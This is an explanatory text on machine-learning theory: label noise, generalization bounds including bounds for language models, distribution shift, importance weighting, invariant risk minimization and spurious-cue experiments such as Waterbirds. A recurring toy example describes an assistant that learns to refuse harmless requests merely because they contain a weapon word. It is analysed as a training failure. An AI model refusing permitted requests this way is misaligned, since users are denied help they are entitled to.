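If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the correct rule disagrees with that fraction of them. A rule with a true error of d disagrees with a fraction η + d(1 − 2η), because a wrong label sometimes matches the rule's wrong answer. For a rule with 5% error, the gap between the two disagreement rates is 5 percentage points without noise, 3 points (23% versus 20%) when 20% of the labels are wrong, and 1 point when 40% are wrong. Since the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of this gap, noise multiplies that number by 1/(1 − 2η)².

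| Wrong labels | Multiplier | Examples for the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 8,700 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 24,100 |
| 40% | 25 | 217,000 |
| 49% | 2,500 | 21.7 million |

The figures start from 8,700 because this bound keeps the selected rule's true error below 5%, which requires estimates twice as precise as before. Angluin and Laird also cite a sharper bound by Laird that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². When labels are wrong 50% of the time, they carry no information, so no amount of data helps.

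More data can overcome random errors, but systematic errors are much worse. Suppose that harmless requests containing a weapon word make up 10% of the data, and that nervous labellers mark 60% of them "refuse" but label everything else correctly. Only 6% of all labels are wrong. But the intended rule disagrees with that 6%, while "refuse if the request is harmful or contains a weapon word" disagrees with only 4%. A learner that minimises disagreements will settle on the over-cautious rule, and more data will make that outcome more certain. Angluin and Laird construct a similar case, in which the mean error rate is below one half but the wrong rule still disagrees with fewer labels than the right one.

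Deliberate corruption is the extreme case. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that in several models where an adversary chooses how to corrupt the examples, no learner can achieve an error rate much lower than the share of corrupted examples.

### Why the count fails for neural networks

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested several networks, one of which has 1,649,402 weights. If the computer stores each weight as a 32-bit number, there are about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. The first formula uses only the logarithm of this number, but it still requires about 730 million examples. The network was trained on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Without any of the usual techniques against overfitting, it still classified 85.75%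 of the test images correctly.

The count would be too pessimistic if training only ever used a small, well-behaved part of this enormous set. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing every label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck and the labels no longer had any relation to the images. The same network, with the same training settings, reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories, a network matched 95.2% of more than a million random labels. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise.

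A guarantee that depends only on the set of rules the network can represent must be the same for both experiments, because that set was the same. Accuracy fell by 90 points between training and test in one of them, so the guarantee must allow for a fall that large, which makes it useless for the network that learned the true labels. Guarantees based on VC dimension have this problem: if a network can fit any labelling of 50,000 images, its VC dimension is at least 50,000, and the bound requires more than 30 million examples.

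*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also rejects the idea of a hidden restriction to simple rules, because training limited to such rules would have failed to fit the random labels. The standard remedies for overfitting don't explain the difference either. Zhang and colleagues found that techniques such as penalising large weights improved test accuracy by a few percentage points, but networks did well without them. The techniques also often failed to stop networks from fitting random labels.

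### Counting bits instead of rules

The way out is to judge the rule that training actually found instead of everything it might have found. The first proof shares out the permitted risk of failure, δ, equally among all the rules. It works just as well with unequal shares, provided that the developers fix them before seeing the data. They can give a larger share to rules with short descriptions, so that a rule that takes C bits to write down gets a share of 2^(−C). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

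true error ≤ training error + √((C × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The formula no longer includes the number of rules. A model with billions of weights can have a strong guarantee if someone can compress it into a small file without making it much worse.

The formula also distinguishes Zhang and colleagues' two experiments. A random choice among ten labels takes 3.3 bits to record, so 50,000 of them take about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them all almost certainly can't be described in fewer bits, because anyone with the images could use the network to recover the labels. The second term is then about 107 percentage points, so the formula guarantees nothing, as it should for random labels. If the network that learned the true labels could be described in 10,000 bits, the term would be about 26 points.

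PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to learners that spread probability over many settings of the weights. The penalty depends on how far training moves the learner from its prior. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a "non-vacuous" guarantee for neural networks in 2017, meaning one that was better than guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used off-the-shelf compression to reach larger networks, but its bounds were "far from tight". By 2022, researchers could guarantee an error of at most 40.9% for one ImageNet model, compared with 99.9% for guessing.

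### Guarantees for language models

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave the first non-trivial guarantee for this task in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained a version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, so that the trained model had a very short description. This let them guarantee that its first choice for the next token would be wrong at most 96.41% of the time in new documents, compared with 99.99% for random guessing.

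That guarantee is very weak, and it covers only a heavily compressed version of the model, not the ordinary one. The formula assumes independent examples, but the tokens in a document depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues had to count each document as one example. With so few examples, only extreme compression gave a useful bound, and the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

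In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count each token as a data point. They applied their bound to Meta's LLaMA2 models, with each weight cut to two bits, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. They guaranteed that the 7-billion-weight model's first choice for the next token would be wrong at most 47.5% of the time. For the 70-billion-weight model the limit was 58.26%, although larger models fit the data better. The larger model's limit is higher because, by the formula above, two bits per weight add a penalty of about 20 percentage points for that model and only about 6 for the smaller one.

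The change from documents to tokens also means that the guarantee covers only passages already in the dataset, not new ones. It limits the average error in predicting a freshly drawn next token after each of those passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is still informative, because many different tokens could plausibly follow most passages. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the quantity they bound had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This gives their argument some support, though many things improve together as models of one family get larger.

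*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for models and datasets that grow together, at about 20 training tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The bound improved with size across the Pythia family of open models. Loss is measured in nats, a logarithmic unit in which 2 nats per token is as uncertain as a choice among about 7 equally likely tokens. In a typical case with a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound allows the expected loss to be about 1.8 nats higher. The total of 3.8 nats is equivalent to a choice among about 45 equally likely tokens, compared with 50,000 when guessing from the whole vocabulary. Like the 2024 guarantee, this one covers new tokens that follow passages from the training data.

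The largest part of the 1.8 nats comes from the length of the model's description. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortens this considerably by describing how to retrain the model instead of listing its weights. A "student" model generates possible training texts for itself, and a "teacher" that has learned from real data picks which ones the student trains on. Anyone who knows the starting point and the list of picks can rebuild the student. The list is short because it needs bits only where the teacher and student disagree. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the description took about one bit per weight, and less for larger models. In Finzi and colleagues' example, going from three bits per weight to one would reduce the 1.8 nats to roughly 0.7.

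The guarantee applies to the student, which is an approximate copy of the teacher. Qiu and colleagues also used the guarantee to study repetition. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the description grew faster than the loss fell. The best guarantee came after about one pass through the data, so in these calculations repeated text could not replace new text.

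None of these guarantees covers how well a model answers users' requests. In the 2024 work, the chat versions of LLaMA2 had weaker guarantees than the originals because fine-tuning for conversation had made them worse at predicting the dataset's text. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound how often a model gets a task right, which is closer to what developers want. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, to solve problems with automatically checkable answers. Because the base model existed before this training, they had to describe only the changes to it, which they compressed on average to about one fifteen-thousandth of the size of the changes that a standard fine-tuning method made.

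With 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the compressed model's score. The tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million training problems each. These guarantees are far tighter than those for pretraining, but they require the base model to be independent of the training problems, which it would not be if its pretraining text contained them. Zhu and colleagues have not shown that the necessary compression is possible for much larger models.

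### Error on which examples?

All these guarantees concern error on the training distribution. Angluin and Laird say their customs official's rule might not apply to traffic elsewhere in the country. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds hold only if deployment matches training or labelled examples from the new setting are available.

Error on the training distribution also weights each situation by how common it is. If one request in a thousand is harmful without a weapon word, or harmless with one, then the rule "refuse if a weapon word appears" has an error of 0.1%, well within the 5% standard. To exclude this rule, the developers would have to set ε below 0.1%, which takes more than 10,000 examples even when some rule makes no errors.

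The original toy demonstrations contained no such requests, so the rule "refuse if a weapon word appears" has zero error on that distribution. It meets the guarantee for every ε, whether there are 203 demonstrations or 203 million. If users then send all eight kinds of request equally often, the assistant gives the wrong response to half of them.

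## What can be guaranteed when use differs from training

An average error depends on the mix of examples behind it. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong response to 1% of polite requests and 40% of rude ones. If 98% of the requests in its training distribution are polite, its error there is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40% = 1.78%.

If half the requests in use are rude, its error in use is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%.

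More data in the same proportions doesn't correct this. With ten times as many requests, the developers would measure the 1.78% more precisely, but the assistant would still get a fifth of its users' requests wrong. They would find the problem only by measuring the error on rude requests separately, which they probably wouldn't do unless they already suspected that rudeness matters. Some deployed products have had similar gaps between groups of people.

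The mix also affects which rule training selects. A second rule might be wrong for 3% of polite requests and 5% of rude ones, giving an error rate of 3.04% on the training distribution and 4% in use. Training that minimises average error would select the first rule, even though that rule makes about five times as many mistakes in use.

### Importance weighting

If the developers know the proportions in use, they can correct for the mismatch by counting some examples more than others. The usual method, importance weighting, gives each example a weight equal to its probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. Here a polite request gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.98, or about 0.51, and a rude one gets 0.5 / 0.02 = 25. The developers multiply each mistake by its weight and then take the average. For the first rule this gives

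0.98 × 0.51 × 1% + 0.02 × 25 × 40% = 20.5%,

which is the error in use. The second rule's weighted error is 4%, so training on weighted examples would select it. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, confirm that the weighted error is right on average, provided that the weights are correct. The method also assumes that the right response to any given request is the same in training and in use.

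The price is precision. Of 10,000 training requests only about 200 are rude, and those 200 determine half of the result. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives as the number of examples times the squared mean of the weights, divided by the mean of their squares. The mean weight here is 1, and the mean squared weight is

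0.98 × 0.51² + 0.02 × 25² ≈ 12.755.

So 10,000 examples carry about as much information as 10,000 / 12.755 ≈ 784 examples from the deployment distribution. The same mean squared weight appears in the guarantee that Cortes and colleagues prove. For the 256 toy rules, 10,000 examples and a 1% risk of failure, the true error could exceed the weighted error by up to about 18 percentage points. If the data had matched deployment, the same formula would give a gap of less than 5 points.

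The figure of 784 is only a rule of thumb. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, notes that the survey version of the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. Here they are correlated, because the mistakes are concentrated among the heavily weighted requests. If the developers measure the two groups' error rates separately and average them, the result for the first rule is about as precise as one from 543 requests drawn directly from deployment. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the formula's derivation involves so many approximations that it is hard to defend even as a reasonable estimate.

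By the rule of thumb, the developers would need about 128,000 requests in the original proportions to match 10,000 that are half polite and half rude. Collecting rude requests may be much cheaper.

Weighting works less well as the weights become more extreme. Cortes and colleagues give an example in which training and deployment data follow bell curves with the same centre, but the deployment data have ten times the spread. The few training examples far from the centre get enormous weights. The largest weight grows almost in proportion to the number of examples, so more data don't dilute it. In a similar two-dimensional experiment, the learned rule's error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples when the training data had 0.3 times the spread of the deployment data. When the ratio was 0.75, the method learned fairly quickly.

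Large neural networks add another difficulty because they can often fit every training example. A rule that makes no mistakes on those examples has a weighted error of zero whatever the weights are, so weighting can't distinguish between rules that fit. At most, weighting can influence which of these rules training reaches.

### Situations that never appear

If the training data contain no rude requests, the weight for a rude request is 0.5 / 0, which is undefined, and there are no examples to apply it to. If the toy demonstrations cover only polite requests, 16 rules still fit them, and no choice of weights can distinguish between those rules.

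Training data can be unrepresentative of deployment without lacking diversity. If 98% of the training examples are polite but half the inputs in deployment are rude, the data still cover both groups, and weighting can correct the proportions with some loss of precision. If all the examples are polite, the data lack diversity, and weighting cannot correct this because there are no rude examples to weight.

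Representative data can lack diversity too. If one request in 1,000 is of some dangerous kind, a representative sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. Developers who collect extra examples of rare situations make their data less representative, but they can still estimate the average error in use by weighting the examples to match how often each situation occurs. Weighting can't correct for situations that are missing from the data.

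When there are only eight kinds of request, we can easily see which are missing from the training data. But almost every photograph or piece of free text that a model receives in deployment is new in some respect, so we have to ask whether the difference matters to the rule.

### A limit on error in deployment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a formal answer. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users and then has to work for a new one. Leaving aside an allowance for sampling error, they prove that for every candidate rule

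deployment error ≤ training error + ½ × divergence + λ.

The divergence measures how much the inputs differ between training and deployment, counting only differences that affect the candidate rules' outputs. Any two of these rules may disagree on a larger or smaller share of inputs in deployment than in training. Half the divergence is the largest such gap for any pair of rules. If no candidate rule depends on an email's font, a change of font does not increase the divergence.

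The last term, λ, concerns the single rule that does best on training and deployment together. It is the sum of that rule's two error rates. (This λ has nothing to do with the local learning coefficient.)

The proof compares the learned rule with the best joint rule, the reference. Whenever the learned rule is wrong in deployment, either the reference is also wrong or the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree is at most half the divergence higher in deployment than in training. Whenever they disagree in training, at least one of them is wrong. The learned rule's deployment error is therefore at most its training error, plus half the divergence, plus the reference's errors in training and deployment.

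In the original toy case, the rule "refuse if a weapon word appears" made no mistakes in training but was wrong half the time once users sent all eight kinds of request equally often. The bound on its error in deployment is also 50%. Its training error is zero, and λ is zero because "refuse if harmful" is right everywhere. Half the divergence is 50%, because the two rules disagree on the four kinds of request missing from training, which make up half of deployment.

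A smaller set of candidates can give a better guarantee for the same data. If the only candidates were "refuse if harmful" and "refuse if the request is harmful or contains a weapon word", they would disagree only on harmless requests that contain a weapon word. Half the divergence would then fall to 25%, and so would the bound.

Developers can estimate the first two terms. They measure training error on labelled examples. To estimate the divergence, they train a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, which don't need labels. If even the best such classifier barely beats guessing, the divergence is small. Finding the best one is usually impractical, so Ben-David and colleagues use an approximation in their experiments. The estimate also takes a lot of data. With a VC dimension of 8, as in the toy case, and a 1% risk of failure, the allowance for sampling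 error is about 51 percentage points with 10,000 inputs from each source, and about 6 with a million from each.

λ is different because it includes an error rate in deployment, which nobody can measure without deployment labels. Unlabelled email may reveal that the new user receives many newsletters, but not whether the user wants them. If existing users mark those newsletters as junk and the new user reads them, no single filter suits everyone, and λ is large. In practice developers assume that it is small.

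Ben-David and colleagues analyse the case where a few labelled examples from deployment are available. The learner minimises a weighted average of its error on this small sample and its error on a large training sample. The best weighting depends on the sizes of the two samples and on the divergence between training and deployment data, and its guarantee is never worse than the one from using the deployment sample alone.

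### Why unlabelled data are not enough

The bound leaves open whether another method could do without one of its terms. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming covariate shift can't replace either a small divergence or a small λ. Covariate shift, an assumption many hoped would help, means that the right output for any given input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes.

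One of their constructions works like house numbers on a street. The training examples are the odd-numbered houses, which never flood, and the deployment examples are the even-numbered houses, which all flood. Each candidate rule picks a cut-off and predicts floods for every house with a lower number. Any stretch of the street contains about the same share of the odd houses as of the even houses, so the divergence is tiny. The true rule, "even houses flood", is also the same in training and deployment. But the learner fits the training data perfectly by predicting no floods, and is wrong about every house in deployment. λ is close to 1 because no single cut-off works for both odd and even houses. A more flexible learner would have the same problem, since an unlabelled list of even numbers contains no information about flooding.

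In a second construction, λ is small and the divergence is large. Inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the training inputs are spread evenly over that range. Each candidate rule answers "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it. The training labels are "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" again from 0.9 to 1. The best cut-off for these data is 0.7, which is wrong only for the top tenth of the range.

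In deployment, all inputs lie in that top tenth. Importance weighting then ignores everything below 0.9 and moves the cut-off to 1. This reduces the error from 100% to zero if the right answer in deployment is "yes", as in training, but raises it from zero to 100% if the right answer is "no". The learner receives the same labelled and unlabelled data in both cases, so the data can't show whether weighting will help.

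As described, the second case breaks the covariate shift assumption because the right answer for the top tenth has changed. The full proof satisfies the assumption by alternating training and deployment points within the top tenth. Any learning method's error rates in the two cases then add up to 100%, so it does no better than guessing in at least one of them.

These are worst cases, and real tasks may be easier. But the theorems cover every possible algorithm, so a guarantee without labels from deployment requires further assumptions about how training and deployment are related.

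### Learning from differences between sources

One such assumption is that the intended relation between inputs and outputs holds everywhere, while spurious cues vary from place to place. Data from several places can then expose those cues. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of pictures of cows, 80% of them on green pasture in one country and 90% in another. A cow's shape is the same in both countries, but the link between cows and grass differs, which suggests that a model shouldn't rely on the grass.

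They call each such source of data an environment. In their main test, a model predicts a label from images of coloured digits. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces this test to two cues, the digit's shape and its colour. The table shows how often each cue points to the right label.

| Cue | First environment | Second environment | Both pooled | Deployment |
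|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

A learner that pools the training data follows the colour, because colour predicts the label more often than shape does, and is then wrong 90% of the time in deployment. A learner that keeps the training environments separate can detect that only the colour's reliability changes between them. If it follows the shape instead, it is wrong 25% of the time in every environment, including deployment.

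This is a stronger argument for diversity than the toy case, where a varied example helped by contradicting a rule that had fitted perfectly until then. Here the colour rule fits better than the intended rule in both environments, and the difference between the environments shows that it is the wrong rule.

The learner needs to know which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the standard practice of shuffling data destroys this information. The makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike, and so lost the information about what was stable from one writer to the next. The environments also need to differ from each other, however many there are. Two random halves of one dataset have the same mix of examples, so comparing them can't show which cues are stable.

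Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, turns the idea into a training goal. It looks for features of the input for which the same final decision rule is best in every environment, and among these it prefers those with the lowest total error. This search is hard to do directly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the error in each environment. The penalty is the square of the rate at which the error changes as all the model's outputs are scaled up or down. It is zero if the outputs are already at the best scale in every environment.

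Ignoring an unstable cue makes a model less accurate where the cue is still reliable. If the colour in the table had stayed right 85% of the time in deployment, a model that ignored it would have been wrong 25% of the time instead of 15%. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about cows and grass. An invariant rule protects against the worst environment, which may not be the one where people use the model.

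### How many environments it takes

Two environments were enough in the table because there was only one unstable cue. With two, one cue might be right 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, while the other is right 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. Added together, they look equally reliable in both environments, so a learner could mistake the combination for a stable cue.

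Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove a general version of this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They assume that the input is a linear mixture of stable and unstable features, and that the learner has unlimited data from each environment. Apart from some degenerate cases, IRM finds the intended rule if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, some rule that uses unstable features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training error than the intended rule, so IRM selects it. With 20 unstable features, a developer would need 21 environments, however many examples the first 20 provided.

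A photograph could have thousands of unstable features, but few developers have thousands of distinct sources. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem also required the number of environments to grow with the size of the problem, though two were often enough in their experiments. They suspected that many real problems are easier than the theorem implies, but they could not prove a version of it for non-linear models such as neural networks.

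Rosenfeld and colleagues show how IRM can fail in the non-linear case. They construct a rule that ignores the unstable features on nearly all the training data but uses them freely on inputs unlike any in training. IRM's penalty for this rule is close to zero, and distinguishing it from the intended rule could take exponentially many examples. If the correlation between the unstable features and the label reverses in deployment, the rule is wrong almost every time. The only sure protection is to have training environments that roughly cover the possible ones, and then ordinary training would probably do as well as IRM. Several methods proposed as improvements on IRM have the same problem.

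Kamath and colleagues found that the practical version of IRM can fail even with infinitely many environments. In one of their examples, shape indicates the right answer 90% of the time, and colour does so 80% or 75% of the time, depending on the training environment. When colour is right only 10% of the time in deployment, the ideal form of IRM has a loss of 0.18, ordinary training 0.28 and the practical version 0.38. All three give the same yes-or-no answers here, so the differences in loss come from how confident the models are. The method is also unreliable with limited data, because a relation that is identical in two environments will look slightly different in samples from each. In tests on image classifiers, ordinary training has been hard to beat.

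### Newer theory

For linear problems, Gu and colleagues require that whenever a set of features includes a spurious one that helps prediction, the best predictor based on that set differs between at least two environments. When this holds, learning the intended rule takes about as many examples as an ordinary regression would. But they prove that deciding whether any useful invariant rule exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and perfect knowledge of how the variables correlate. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of features. They offer a faster method that works under extra conditions and lets developers choose a compromise between the most predictive rule and the invariant one.

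In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) seek a rule whose error stays below some threshold in nearly all environments in a pool, without searching for invariant features. They assume only that the training environments are a random sample from that pool and that some candidate rule does reasonably well in every environment.

The counting argument for single examples then works for whole environments. With the 256 toy rules, 203 random environments are enough to be 99% sure that any rule whose error stays below the threshold in all of them exceeds it in at most 5% of the pool, provided each environment supplies enough data to measure the rules' errors. For infinite sets of rules, Dwork and colleagues define a counterpart of the VC dimension and prove that the number of environments required grows roughly in proportion to it. The counterpart is never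 much larger than the VC dimension, and it can be far smaller if the environments resemble one another.

To get this guarantee, the learner has to minimise its error in the worst training environment, not its average error. Dwork and colleagues compare a rule that is wrong 30% of the time in every environment with one that is always right in half the environments and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second rule because its average error is lower, at 25%, even though it is no better than guessing in half the environments where people might use it.

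This guarantee allows deployment data to differ from the training data, as long as the deployment environment comes from the same pool as the training environments. For example, a hospital network could sample 200 of its hospitals at random and learn something about the others, but not about clinics in a country where it doesn't operate.

Developers must also divide their effort between adding environments and collecting more examples from each. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a formula in which each environment needs fewer examples as the number of environments rises, down to a fixed minimum. This minimum comes from an upper bound on the error, so smaller samples might still work. For new environments, the bound has an additional term for their distance from the training environments, and Zheng concedes that "there is nothing we can do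 about this term" without access to the new environments.

*GRIT* (2025) approaches the same term differently, splitting the effect of a change in the unstable features into the size of the change and the model's sensitivity to it. Developers can't control the size, but they can reduce the sensitivity by using matched pairs of examples to estimate which features the model should ignore. For the toy assistant, a pair might be "Which knife do I use for bread?" and "Which pan do I use for pancakes?", both of which the assistant answers. Such pairs don't have to reproduce the mix of requests in deployment, but someone has to know to vary the weapon word.

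## Experiments that plant a spurious cue in the training data

A set of photographs contains so many patterns that it is hard to tell which ones a trained network relies on, so experimenters can add one of their own. They pick a feature that should not affect the answer, such as a colour or a background, and arrange the training data so that it usually or always appears with the right label. After training, they test the model on examples where the planted cue and the intended feature indicate different answers. Since they know which answer goes with each, they can tell from the model's mistakes what it relied on.

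### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on Coloured MNIST, a dataset with this design. They gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 another, then switched a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label correctly only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the final label in most of the images in both training environments, but in only 10% of the test images.

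After ordinary training on both environments together, a network correctly classified 87.4% of the training images but only 17.1% of the test images, much worse than guessing. IRM, which is designed to find features that work equally well in both environments, scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network given only greyscale versions of the images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

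This is an unusually hard case because the switched labels make colour a better predictor of the training labels than the digit is. In many real tasks, the object itself is a better predictor than the spurious cue. A clear photograph of a gull, for example, contains enough information to identify the gull whatever the background.

### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. They trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

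| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. After ordinary training, the network's average accuracy was 97.0% on test images in the same proportions as the training data, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 63.7%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so getting 36% of them wrong lowers the network's average accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points.

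Sagawa and colleagues compared two remedies. Upweighting, a form of importance weighting, draws images from all the groups equally often. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, raises a group's weight during training whenever its loss is high, so training concentrates on the worst-performing group.

They also used two datasets with cues that nobody had planted. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so gender is a cue for hair colour. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a cue for contradiction. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

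| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group by nearly 28 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.5. Upweighting failed on MultiNLI, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

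These gains depend on stopping the network from fitting every training image. With the usual settings, networks classified nearly all the training images in every group correctly, which left group DRO almost nothing to correct. On CelebA it then did no better than ordinary training, and both had a test accuracy of 41.1% in the worst group. The theory predicts this problem with weighting for networks that make no mistakes on their training data.

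Sagawa and colleagues therefore imposed a penalty on large weights that was 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds. Ordinary training then got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, and its worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO still got 97.5% of the worst group's training images right, and its worst-group test accuracy was 84.6%. Smaller groups lose more accuracy between training and test, so a further adjustment aimed for a lower training loss in those groups. This raised worst-group test accuracy to 90.5%.

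### Throwing data away

Group DRO needs a label for the background of every training image. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, used the same labels for a cruder method, discarding images at random from the larger groups until every group was as small as the smallest one. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images, 56 in each of the four groups.

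Networks trained on the 224 images were 89.1% accurate on the worst group. Ordinary training on the full dataset gave 85.5%, and group DRO gave 87.1% with a wide margin of error. Deleting 95% of the data had improved the result, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues question the usual advice to "just collect more data". But balance was not always enough. On MultiNLI, their best simple method reached 69.6% on the worst group, compared with 78.0% for group DRO.

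Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' 85.5% for ordinary training is far above the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reported on the same dataset. The most likely reason is tuning. They tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate set of validation images. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. So even the methods that ignored the groups during training relied on someone knowing about the cue when choosing a model.

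### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background to classify images may still have learned to recognise birds. To check this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They tested the networks on birds against natural backgrounds and on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

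| Matching backgrounds in training | Natural background | Plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks could identify the birds almost equally well when the background was removed. The main problem was that the last layer, which combines the features detected by earlier layers into a decision, gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

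These networks had an advantage on Waterbirds because they had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern without such pretraining in Shah and colleagues' joined images of digits and vehicles. Even a new last layer could not reliably identify the vehicle when the two halves matched in every training image, but when 1% or 5% of the images had mismatched halves, it could do so almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. So a few bias-conflicting examples can lead a network to learn the intended feature even if the network does not yet rely on that feature.

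In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) went beyond these benchmarks and applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They found that it could improve performance on the worst group, but the model remained susceptible to spurious cues.

Some researchers had reported that the method helped even when the new images were a random part of the original, unbalanced training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They found that retraining brought no improvement when the new images had the same group proportions as the old ones, and large improvements when the groups were better balanced. They had first suspected that networks represent training images in an unusually compressed way, so that fresh images would give the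 last layer better information, but their experiments did not support this. They also found that two recent variants that seem to work without group labels balance the groups indirectly. One of them gives more weight to images that were difficult for the original network, many of which are bias-conflicting.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Experimenters who plant a cue know which wrong rule to look for. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used a method that does not require this knowledge. They trained the same kind of model repeatedly on the same data, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. The resulting models did equally well on held-out data.

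D'Amour and colleagues then gave the models three kinds of stress test. Some measured accuracy for separate subgroups, such as people with different skin types. Others changed the whole test set, for instance by adding noise to the images or using data from another instrument. The rest altered individual inputs in ways that should have changed the answer predictably or not at all. Models that had tied on the held-out data behaved differently under these tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

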